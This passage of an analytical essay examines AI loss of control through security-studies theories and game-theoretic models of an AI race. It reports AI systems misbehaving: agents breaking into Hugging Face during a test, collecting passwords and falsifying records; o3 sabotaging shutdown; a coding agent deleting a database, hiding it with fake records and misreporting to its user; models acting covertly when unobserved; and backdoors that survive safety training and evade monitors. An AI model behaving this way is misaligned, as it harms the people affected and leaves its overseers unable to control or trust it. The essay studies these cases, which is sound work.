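Forecasts could still become more useful. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance drops on less familiar ones. Researchers could start with questions about control that have clear answers within a year, such as how many companies will report that their agents broke into someone else's network, or how long the longest break-in will go unnoticed. The answers would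 depend partly on how honestly companies report, but forecasters would then have a track record on control as well as on capability.

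## Can security studies treat loss of control as a familiar problem?

Security scholars can study loss of control with their existing theories about nuclear accidents, disobedient armies, terrorists and surprise attacks, because an AI agent that nobody controls has something in common with each of these. If one of the theories fits well enough, the state-centric view can account for events like the break-in at Hugging Face without much change, and governments already know roughly what to do.

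### An accident in a complex system

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and in which one failure quickly leads to the next. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

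Much of the Hugging Face attack looks like this. It needed some impossible tasks, a shared service that could carry messages, login details that people had left on the internet, and a team at OpenAI whose colleagues did not know what it had seen. None of these is remarkable alone. Perrow's ideas also suggest sensible precautions, such as running fewer agents at once and pausing between stages so that one mistake is less likely to set off another.

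Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) rely on the same comparison in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They point to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where machines behaved in ways that operators could not correct in time, and conclude that loss of control is an established engineering challenge. That conclusion is premature, because they concede a page later that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The comparison also overlooks the possibility that an AI system might try to get around its operators, which a failed reactor does not do.

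This difference undermines a basic method of safety engineering, which is to put several independent barriers in the way of a disaster. If three barriers each fail one time in 100, all three fail together about one time in a million. But suppose an agent can try each barrier 100 times, with a 1% chance of success on each try, and keep whatever works. Its chance of getting through any one barrier is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and its chance of getting through all three is about one in four.

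Agents have worked around a barrier in laboratory tests. Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer, but some models still sabotaged the shutdown.

Accident investigators would have trouble too. After an air crash they can usually trust the flight recorder, but an AI system may leave false evidence about what happened. The coding agent that deleted a company's database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data.

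### A disloyal subordinate

Economists use principal-agent theory to study situations in which one person relies on another who knows more and wants something different. ("Agent" here does not refer to AI.) Scholars of civil-military relations apply the theory to generals, who understand war better than the politicians they answer to and may exaggerate a threat or delay carrying out an order they dislike.

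In a simple model, a subordinate disobeys when the gain from doing so, *G*, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that a superior finds out and *L* is the loss from punishment. A leader can therefore discourage disobedience by watching more closely, punishing more harshly or appointing people who have less to gain from it.

This theory fits AI agents better than Perrow's does, particularly on monitoring. Soldiers tend to behave better during an inspection, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research similarly found that models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were being tested.

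Close monitoring may still miss the worst behaviour. In another experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, models trained on user feedback learned to identify users who were easy to manipulate, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved properly with everyone else. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

*G* and *L* make the theory hard to apply to AI agents. Politicians know roughly what generals want, such as bigger budgets and victory, and that they fear losing their careers. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a scoring check that did not exist, which few supervisors would have guessed. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, so a threat to end their runs would probably not have stopped them.

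On the other hand, developers have powers over their models that no government has over its generals. They can read a model's notes, test it in thousands of staged situations that tempt it to misbehave before they release it, and retrain it if they dislike the results. In these respects, an AI agent should be easier to control than an army.

But retraining is less reliable than it sounds. Researchers have trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and the safety training sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide it better. A developer that keeps correcting whatever its inspectors find may end up with a model that is good at passing inspections.

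Leaders also like to have one subordinate watch another, which works best when the two have different interests. But two copies of the same model may have the same faults. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack faced this problem when they used one of the models involved to read the transcripts.

### A new kind of adversary

Governments could instead treat an uncontrolled agent as an enemy. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might become "an independent actor on the global stage". Such a system could break out of the computers meant to contain it, act across the internet and resist attempts to turn it off. The testimony drew on a RAND paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd.

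Police forces and armies have long experience of enemies that are not states, including pirates, terrorists and ransomware gangs. Much of what they do would also work against AI agents. They can guard likely targets, cut off money and share information with other governments without knowing what the enemy wants. Rival states might even work together, as rival navies have done against pirates. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise run by Smith and colleagues wanted this kind of cooperation.

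Deterrence is harder to apply to AI agents. A government can deter an enemy by making an attack unlikely to succeed, and this may work on an agent that gives up when an attack takes too much effort. A government can also threaten to punish the enemy afterwards, but this only works if the enemy has something to lose, and an agent whose only goal is to finish a task may not. States have responded to a similar problem with suicide bombers by threatening the organisations that send them, but an agent without an owner has no such organisation behind it.

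The sovereign agents that worry CNAS should in one way be the easiest to threaten, because an agent that wants to survive has something to lose. But a threat only works with a promise to leave the agent alone if it behaves. A government that intends to shut down every ownerless agent it finds cannot make that promise, so the agent has little reason to behave. Dean Ball's identifiers for self-sovereign agents would make the promise possible, because only criminal agents would lose their money. Even so, an agent with 1,000 copies would lose little if the police destroyed one.

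### Watching for warning signs

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts drew up lists of things the Soviet Union would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or preparing missiles, and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want to use this method for AI. They call a worrying behaviour that might occur an "indicator" and documented evidence that it has occurred an "indication". They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, as well as interviews and two crisis exercises, and chose seven indicators:

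- **Scheming:** pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting people who are easy to influence, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** giving people false beliefs, including by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or data that nobody granted.
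- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal. In one video game, the coin was always at the far right during training. When researchers moved it, the AI ignored it and kept running right.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing good habits after release.

They report that all seven have already occurred somewhere, though some of their evidence is thin. For example, they cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-written code files, but do not say how often human programmers make the same mistakes.

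They also propose a scale of severity, similar to the levels that Britain uses for terrorism:

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, or two or more indicators together |
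| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The report came out in February 2026 and takes no position on the current level. The Hugging Face attack shows why it would be hard to set one. The agents were running in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But they also took access that nobody had granted, falsified records and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. The scale works only if the effects of a test stay within the test. Officials could partly fix this by grading incidents by where the harm occurs.

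A more stubborn problem is that scheming and deception are harder to detect than an army. Analysts who saw no troop movements could be fairly confident that no invasion was coming that week. But scheming and deception leave less evidence as models get better at them, so a month without signs of either may mean that nothing is wrong or that the models have become more skilful. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the closest equivalent to a troop movement, because it tends to leave traces in network records.

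Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Control might fail in a way nobody thought to list, companies may have deployed the systems widely before anyone declares level 4, and agents may act faster than people can respond. The events of 2026 showed a more ordinary limit, which is that OpenAI's early warning signs never reached the people who needed them. Intelligence agencies have studied such failures since Pearl Harbor, so they would have useful advice for AI companies.

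### A category of its own

Some security institutions have stopped trying to fit loss of control under another heading. Mitre lists five problems that advanced AI could create for national security:

1. A "wonder weapon" that gives one country a sudden military advantage.
2. A slower shift in the balance of power towards countries that adopt AI well.
3. Non-experts who use AI to develop dangerous weapons.
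4. Artificial entities that act on their own.
5. Instability as countries and companies race to be first.

A state-centric analyst would recognise all but the fourth as competition or misuse. The fourth's inclusion is significant because RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s and has no general bias against thinking about states. Mitre also told the government to plan for a loss of control, just as it should plan for China getting ahead.

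*Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly distinguishes malicious people with powerful AI from models that deceive their makers and try to go rogue. Goldstein wants AI companies to deal with both, since political deadlock in Washington could last for years. Lawmakers have also begun to use loss of control as a category. Stix and colleagues point out that California's frontier AI law names it, and the Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate it.

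The best reason to give loss of control its own heading is that governments might otherwise overlook it when they address other threats. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. For example, a government might give AI agents control of its network defences to keep criminals out. If it considers only misuse, it will see a clear improvement and may not ask what the agents could do with that access if it lost control of them. The separate heading doesn't make the danger any more likely, though. Mitre described a hypothetical future system, and institutions sometimes create categories because a subject is fashionable.

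### When institutions hand over decisions

A warning system or a police force is not much use if no particular AI system misbehaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies slowly, without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by AI systems.

Governments serve people partly because of elections, but Kulveit and colleagues think that governments' dependence on people may matter even more. Governments need workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out the law. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd.

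AI could weaken each kind of dependence. Taxes on AI companies' profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. Officials might rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. Many of these changes would be popular because they could reduce crime and petty corruption and speed up services. People would still vote, but politicians might depend on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what the current law is.

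Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little influence. They also describe an absolute version, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford the basics.

The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives mostly on income from a resource such as oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to. However, it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers in those two countries share much of the money but very little power, so the countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.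 Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are established before it arrives.

An institution can hand decisions to AI without losing control. A ministry that accepts an AI system's advice 99% of the time is still in control if its staff could take over the work within a few weeks. If the people who knew how to do the work have retired and nobody has replaced them, the ministry cannot readily correct the system, even if the system has always followed instructions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a related distinction between losing control *of* AI and losing control *to* it. They compare the second to the early Soviet Union, where citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to a party that had promised to serve them.

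A theorist who treats the state as a fixed actor would probably miss all this. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Kenneth Waltz (1996), the leading figure in structural realism, distinguished theories of international politics from theories that explain what particular governments do. Structural realism explains world politics by how power is distributed among states and leaves aside most of what happens inside them. This simplification helps to explain why very different governments often behave alike. But a country whose software made nearly all its decisions would still be a country, and perhaps a richer and better-armed one. A structural realist would note the rise in its power but couldn't use the theory to show that its people no longer ran it.

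Realists could still explain part of the process. Kulveit and colleagues make a realist argument when they expect governments to hand over decisions to AI partly because countries that keep people in charge of defence and economic planning may fall behind those that don't. For the effects inside each country, they draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced some of the rights that people won to their rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Security scholars know Tilly's work well, so they could study gradual disempowerment using familiar ideas, as long as they stopped treating the state as a single unit.

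Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the conflict and resistance that would slow them down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. They may organise against AI long before it can replace them, and the struggle over its arrival could cause more disruption than the technology itself.

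This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they worry that AI would help governments predict protests and shut them down. The surveillance system in Mali, which one consultant built mostly with Claude, suggests a government already needs fewer willing helpers than it used to. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes early.

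So far there is little sign of the larger change. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. A lasting fall in that share, or a fall in the share of taxes that comes from wages, would be evidence that the process had begun. Governments could also record how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them.

### Do the borrowed theories predict anything?

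A determined scholar can make almost any event fit a favourite theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell when this has gone too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of ideas they are reluctant to give up and a "protective belt" of extra assumptions they change when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions that its rivals would not have made, and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the event.

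Astronomy has examples of both. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They then found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they tried the same explanation but found no planet. Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, a paper from the late 1960s, treats a change that only puts the awkward fact in different words as the worst kind.

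Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, applied this test to realism, particularly its claim that states join forces against a rival that grows too strong. States often don't, and realists have offered many explanations, such as that some states leave the work to others or join the stronger side for profit. Vasquez complained that realists kept changing the theory, would not say what evidence would make them give it up, and had produced few strong findings.

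Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, replied that Vasquez had distorted Lakatos and grouped together realists who start from different assumptions. He also held that the final test of a theory is how well it explains, not predicts. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, thought Vasquez had mistaken one proposition about alliances for the whole programme, but they welcomed the attempt to apply Lakatos.

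The hard core of the state-centric view is its claim about whose choices matter. The July attack is an awkward fact for it, since nobody at OpenAI chose the target. Each of the four borrowed theories could protect the core, and each implies something that one can check:

| Loss of control as... | What it predicts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| An accident | Failures follow from complexity and poor communication, and lead in no particular direction | Half right. OpenAI's teams communicated badly, but most of the agents were looking for the scorer |
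| A disloyal subordinate | Agents behave worse when they think nobody is watching | Right in experiments |
| An adversary | Blocked agents look for another way in, and threats make them hold back | Right about persistence. The effect of threats is unknown |
| A warning problem | Mild signs in tests come before real harm in ordinary use | Half right. There were early signs, but real harm came straight out of a test |

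The theory of the disloyal subordinate does best, but it isn't a clear success for the state-centric view. AI safety researchers had warned for at least a decade that a model might behave well only while people were watching, so a rival programme made the prediction first. The theory also requires AI agents to have aims of their own that matter, which contradicts the tool framing. A defender can give up the tool framing and keep the hard core, just as scholars who study disobedient generals can still hold a state-centric view. That would be an honest and real change of position.

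If analysts use all four theories and pick whichever suits the latest incident, their explanations will rule nothing out, which was Vasquez's complaint about realism. For example, an analyst might reasonably call one break-in an accident because nobody intended it, and the next one insubordination because the agents hid it. Defenders of the state-centric view could avoid this problem by saying now what would change their minds. One fair candidate is an agent that keeps running for several months while a competent government tries to stop it.

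Waltz's standard is easier for them to meet. Perrow's theory helps to explain why OpenAI missed what was happening, and a good explanation is useful even if it comes late. But it doesn't explain why the agents tried to get into Hugging Face. Lakatos also thought that theories in trouble should be given time. Astronomers had accepted for generations that the Earth moves around the Sun before anyone detected, in 1838, the small shift in the stars' positions that this implies.

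People who worry about loss of control should pass the same test. They have long predicted that capable AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown, because both are useful for almost any goal. The password collecting by OpenAI's agents in July and o3's sabotage fit this prediction, but the July agents' sacrifices for one another do not. A researcher who now explains those sacrifices by saying that the agents were preserving the group, but doesn't use that idea to predict what agents will do next, is making the move that Vasquez criticised.

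## Does the risk of losing control change the logic of an AI race?

The risk of losing control can change whether a state should race for the most powerful AI systems. If AI always does what its owner wants, a state gains by racing, whatever its rival does. But if a racing state might lose control of what it builds, it may do better to hold back, provided it trusts its rival to do the same.

### A game with two states

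A simple game shows how this works. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, or to hold back. The numbers are made up for illustration:

- If both states hold back, each gets 0.
- If one races alone and stays in control of its AI, it gains *V* = 10 and its rival loses *W* = 20.
- If both race and the winner stays in control, each is equally likely to be the winner.
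- If a racing state loses control, both states lose *L* = 100. The probability of this is *p* when one state races and *q* when both do. Competition leaves less time for precautions, so *q* is at least as high as *p*.

If one state races alone, it can expect (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*, while the state that held back can expect −(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *L*. If both race, each can expect (1 − *q*) × (*V* − *W*)/2 − *q* × *L*. The table compares what a state can expect when there is no risk of losing control with what it can expect when *p* and *q* are both 15%.

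| | No risk, rival holds back | No risk, rival races | 15% risk, rival holds back | 15% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | −5 | −6.5 | −19.25 |
| Hold back | 0 | −20 | 0 | −32 |

The tool framing amounts to setting *p* and *q* at zero. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both end up with −5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a treaty would help both states but each would gain by breaking it.

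At 15%, a state that races while its rival holds back can expect to lose 6.5, so neither state wants to break a treaty that the other is keeping. But if the rival races, racing is still the best response, because holding back alone leaves the danger in place and gives up the chance of winning. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Racing against a state that holds back is worthwhile only if *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *L*), which is about 9% here. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a loss of control would be. If it were only as bad as losing the race (*L* = 20), the threshold would be 33%. If *L* were 1,000, it would be 1%.

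The amount of trust needed also depends on the risk. If *p* and *q* are both 10%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will too. At 15% it needs to be 66% sure, and at 30% only 31% sure. Leaders who agree that the danger is great can therefore cooperate even if they trust each other little.

When its rival is racing, a state does better to hold back only if joining the race would add a lot to the risk of losing control. If that risk is 15% with one state racing (*p*), it would have to exceed about 28% with both racing (*q*). If *q* is no higher than *p*, a state never gains by holding back alone, however terrible a loss of control would be.

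So adding the risk of losing control can reverse the advice, even though both states are as selfish as before. Their choice depends on what leaders believe about *p*. If the true risk is 30% but both governments think it is 1%, they will race.

The risk of war would have the same effect, as a defender of the state-centric view can point out. If *p* were the chance that racing leads to nuclear war, the arithmetic would be identical, and many security scholars oppose arms races for that reason. But leaving out loss of control can still produce the wrong answer. Suppose racing alone carries a 5% risk of war and a separate 10% risk of losing control, each counted as a loss of 100. An analyst who counts only war will advise racing, while one who counts both risks will advise against it.

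*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) addresses a similar argument to international relations scholars. It describes being overtaken and triggering a war as old dangers of arms races, and losing control of AI as a new one. It calls an analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete".

### Why competition makes AI less safe

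*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to expect *q* to be higher than *p*. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

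A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is half as strong, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. The next table uses the paper's formulas to give the overall chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, meaning that a team gains as much from dropping every precaution as from moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

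| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. But they show that reducing enmity helps, and that knowing teams' positions can be dangerous. A team has more to gain from cutting corners when it knows its rival is close behind than when it knows no one's position, including its own. This complicates the case for governments sharing more information about their AI projects, because knowing whether a rival is racing may help, but knowing how close it is may do harm.

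The model does not allow teams to decide against building AI, or allow teams at full enmity to consider a disaster worse than a rival's success. Both possibilities matter to a government. Without them, the model can explain how a race becomes dangerous, but not when a state would prefer to stay out of one.

### When states would rather hold back

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But an AI system able to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and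 such rapid improvement would leave little time to work out how to control it.

Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. They also count war and the concentration of power at home as reasons for restraint, since a government that won the race might have enough power to end democracy in its own country.

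They also give an example in which a selfish state would race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so it builds. If inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10%, it would hold back.

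The argument therefore depends on inspections. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work. That is optimistic, because ordinary AI work uses the same kind of data centre, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the possibility that one state is ahead. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They chose this figure as a rough estimate from surveys of researchers, who consider broader catastrophes much likelier than extinction. The model has four kinds of result:

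- **Safe harmony:** both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- **Trust:** both would prefer to pause, but only if the other does.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Subversion is the most worrying result for a country that is ahead, because its own caution gives its rival an opening. In the model, states also race more when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. The AI advances of 2026 may therefore have pushed governments toward caution, by making the danger look greater, and also toward racing, by making superintelligence look more attainable.

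Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, which makes a pause more likely. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, such as a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the model depends on what governments believe, and governments often disagree with the public. Two of its creators also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they have an interest in showing that a ban is feasible.

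### Deterring a race with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to restrain a race without relying on trust. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to produce a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would threaten them whether or not the rival kept control of it. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to start such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

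The sabotage could escalate. A government might begin by spying on a laboratory's staff, then secretly damage a model's training, for example by altering its data. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think burying a data centre would not solve the problem, since construction would take three to five times as long and hackers could still get in.

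Sabotage changes the payoffs in the race game. Suppose a sabotaged project gives its owner a payoff of −5, and sabotage always comes before any loss of control. If *p*, the chance of losing control, is zero, a state would need to expect at least a two-in-three chance of sabotage before it gave up racing alone. If *p* is 5%, a 47% chance would be enough. MAIM can therefore deter even leaders who don't believe in loss of control, which makes it unusually attractive to a state-centric strategist.

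Michael Mazarr of RAND and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among those who have questioned whether MAIM would work as deterrence. One difficulty is that a government has to strike first, based on a guess about how advanced a rival's project is, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A government could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

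The attack could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman likewise predict that states would be tempted to attack a rival's project, but they see this as a reason not to race, because a limited strike might escalate. The two papers differ over whether the temptation would prevent a race or turn one into a war. Which happens depends partly on whether leaders take the threat seriously before they have invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

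Sabotage might even make a loss of control more likely. If a foreign agency corrupts a model's training and the owner doesn't notice, the owner may deploy a model that is less reliable than its tests suggested.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets. These are good ideas, but they make MAIM depend, as a treaty would, on states being able to observe each other's projects. A government that can see a rival's project clearly enough to sabotage it can probably see it clearly enough to verify a pause. The threat of sabotage might then be most useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement.

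### The case for racing anyway

The simplest objection to holding back is that *p* may be small. At 3%, a lone racer in the example can expect to gain 6.7, and a state that holds back gives up that gain and gets nothing in return. Nobody can reliably measure *p*, so a government that thinks it is low isn't obviously unreasonable.

States may also be able to reduce *p*. Suppose a state is so far ahead that it can spend a year on safety, cut the risk from 15% to 5%, and still win. It can then expect to gain 4.5 instead of losing 6.5. This is a good argument for having a lead, but only if the leader slows down. Armstrong and colleagues show why a team with a narrow lead might not.

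A more serious objection is that a cautious state may lose to a reckless one. Suppose the cautious state has a 5% risk of losing control if it wins and the reckless state has a 30% risk. If the cautious state holds back, its expected payoff is −44. If it races and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −19.75, partly because it might keep the more dangerous AI from coming first. But this assumes that competition doesn't make either state less careful. If competition raised the two risks to 30% and 60%, the expected payoff from racing would be −45.5, slightly worse than holding back.

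This argument for racing also holds only if the rival is going to race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. The evidence is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

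A government that doesn't know *p* could also try to learn more before committing. Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 30% and the rival is holding back. A state that races at once has an expected payoff of −7.6. If it first finds out which figure is right and races only if the risk is 2%, its expected payoff is 3.9. But waiting has this value only if the rival doesn't race in the meantime, so it still requires trust.

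### What American and Chinese leaders say

President Trump has mostly spoken as if the risk were close to zero. On 13 September he said he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would help address the dangers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that nine days later he told the United Nations he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. On 26 September he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and refused to combine efforts with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

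That is sensible advice if losing the race is the main danger, but bad advice if the leading country's own AI might escape its control, because a lead over China doesn't protect the United States from that.

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated this on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

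The essay shows that a Chinese official publication can treat *p* as greater than zero, but not that Beijing plans to act on it. It doesn't call for slower development, and some readers see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It attacks export controls, which China has obvious reasons to oppose whatever it thinks about superintelligence. It urges countries to stop treating AI as a tool or weapon of rivalry, but proposes starting cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. This might build trust, but it would take a long time to extend cooperation to the laboratories where a loss of control might begin.

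The US and China have taken some small steps together. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails".

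The clearest commitment is that humans should be involved in any major military operation, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both Trump and Xi want (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were being tested at a private company.
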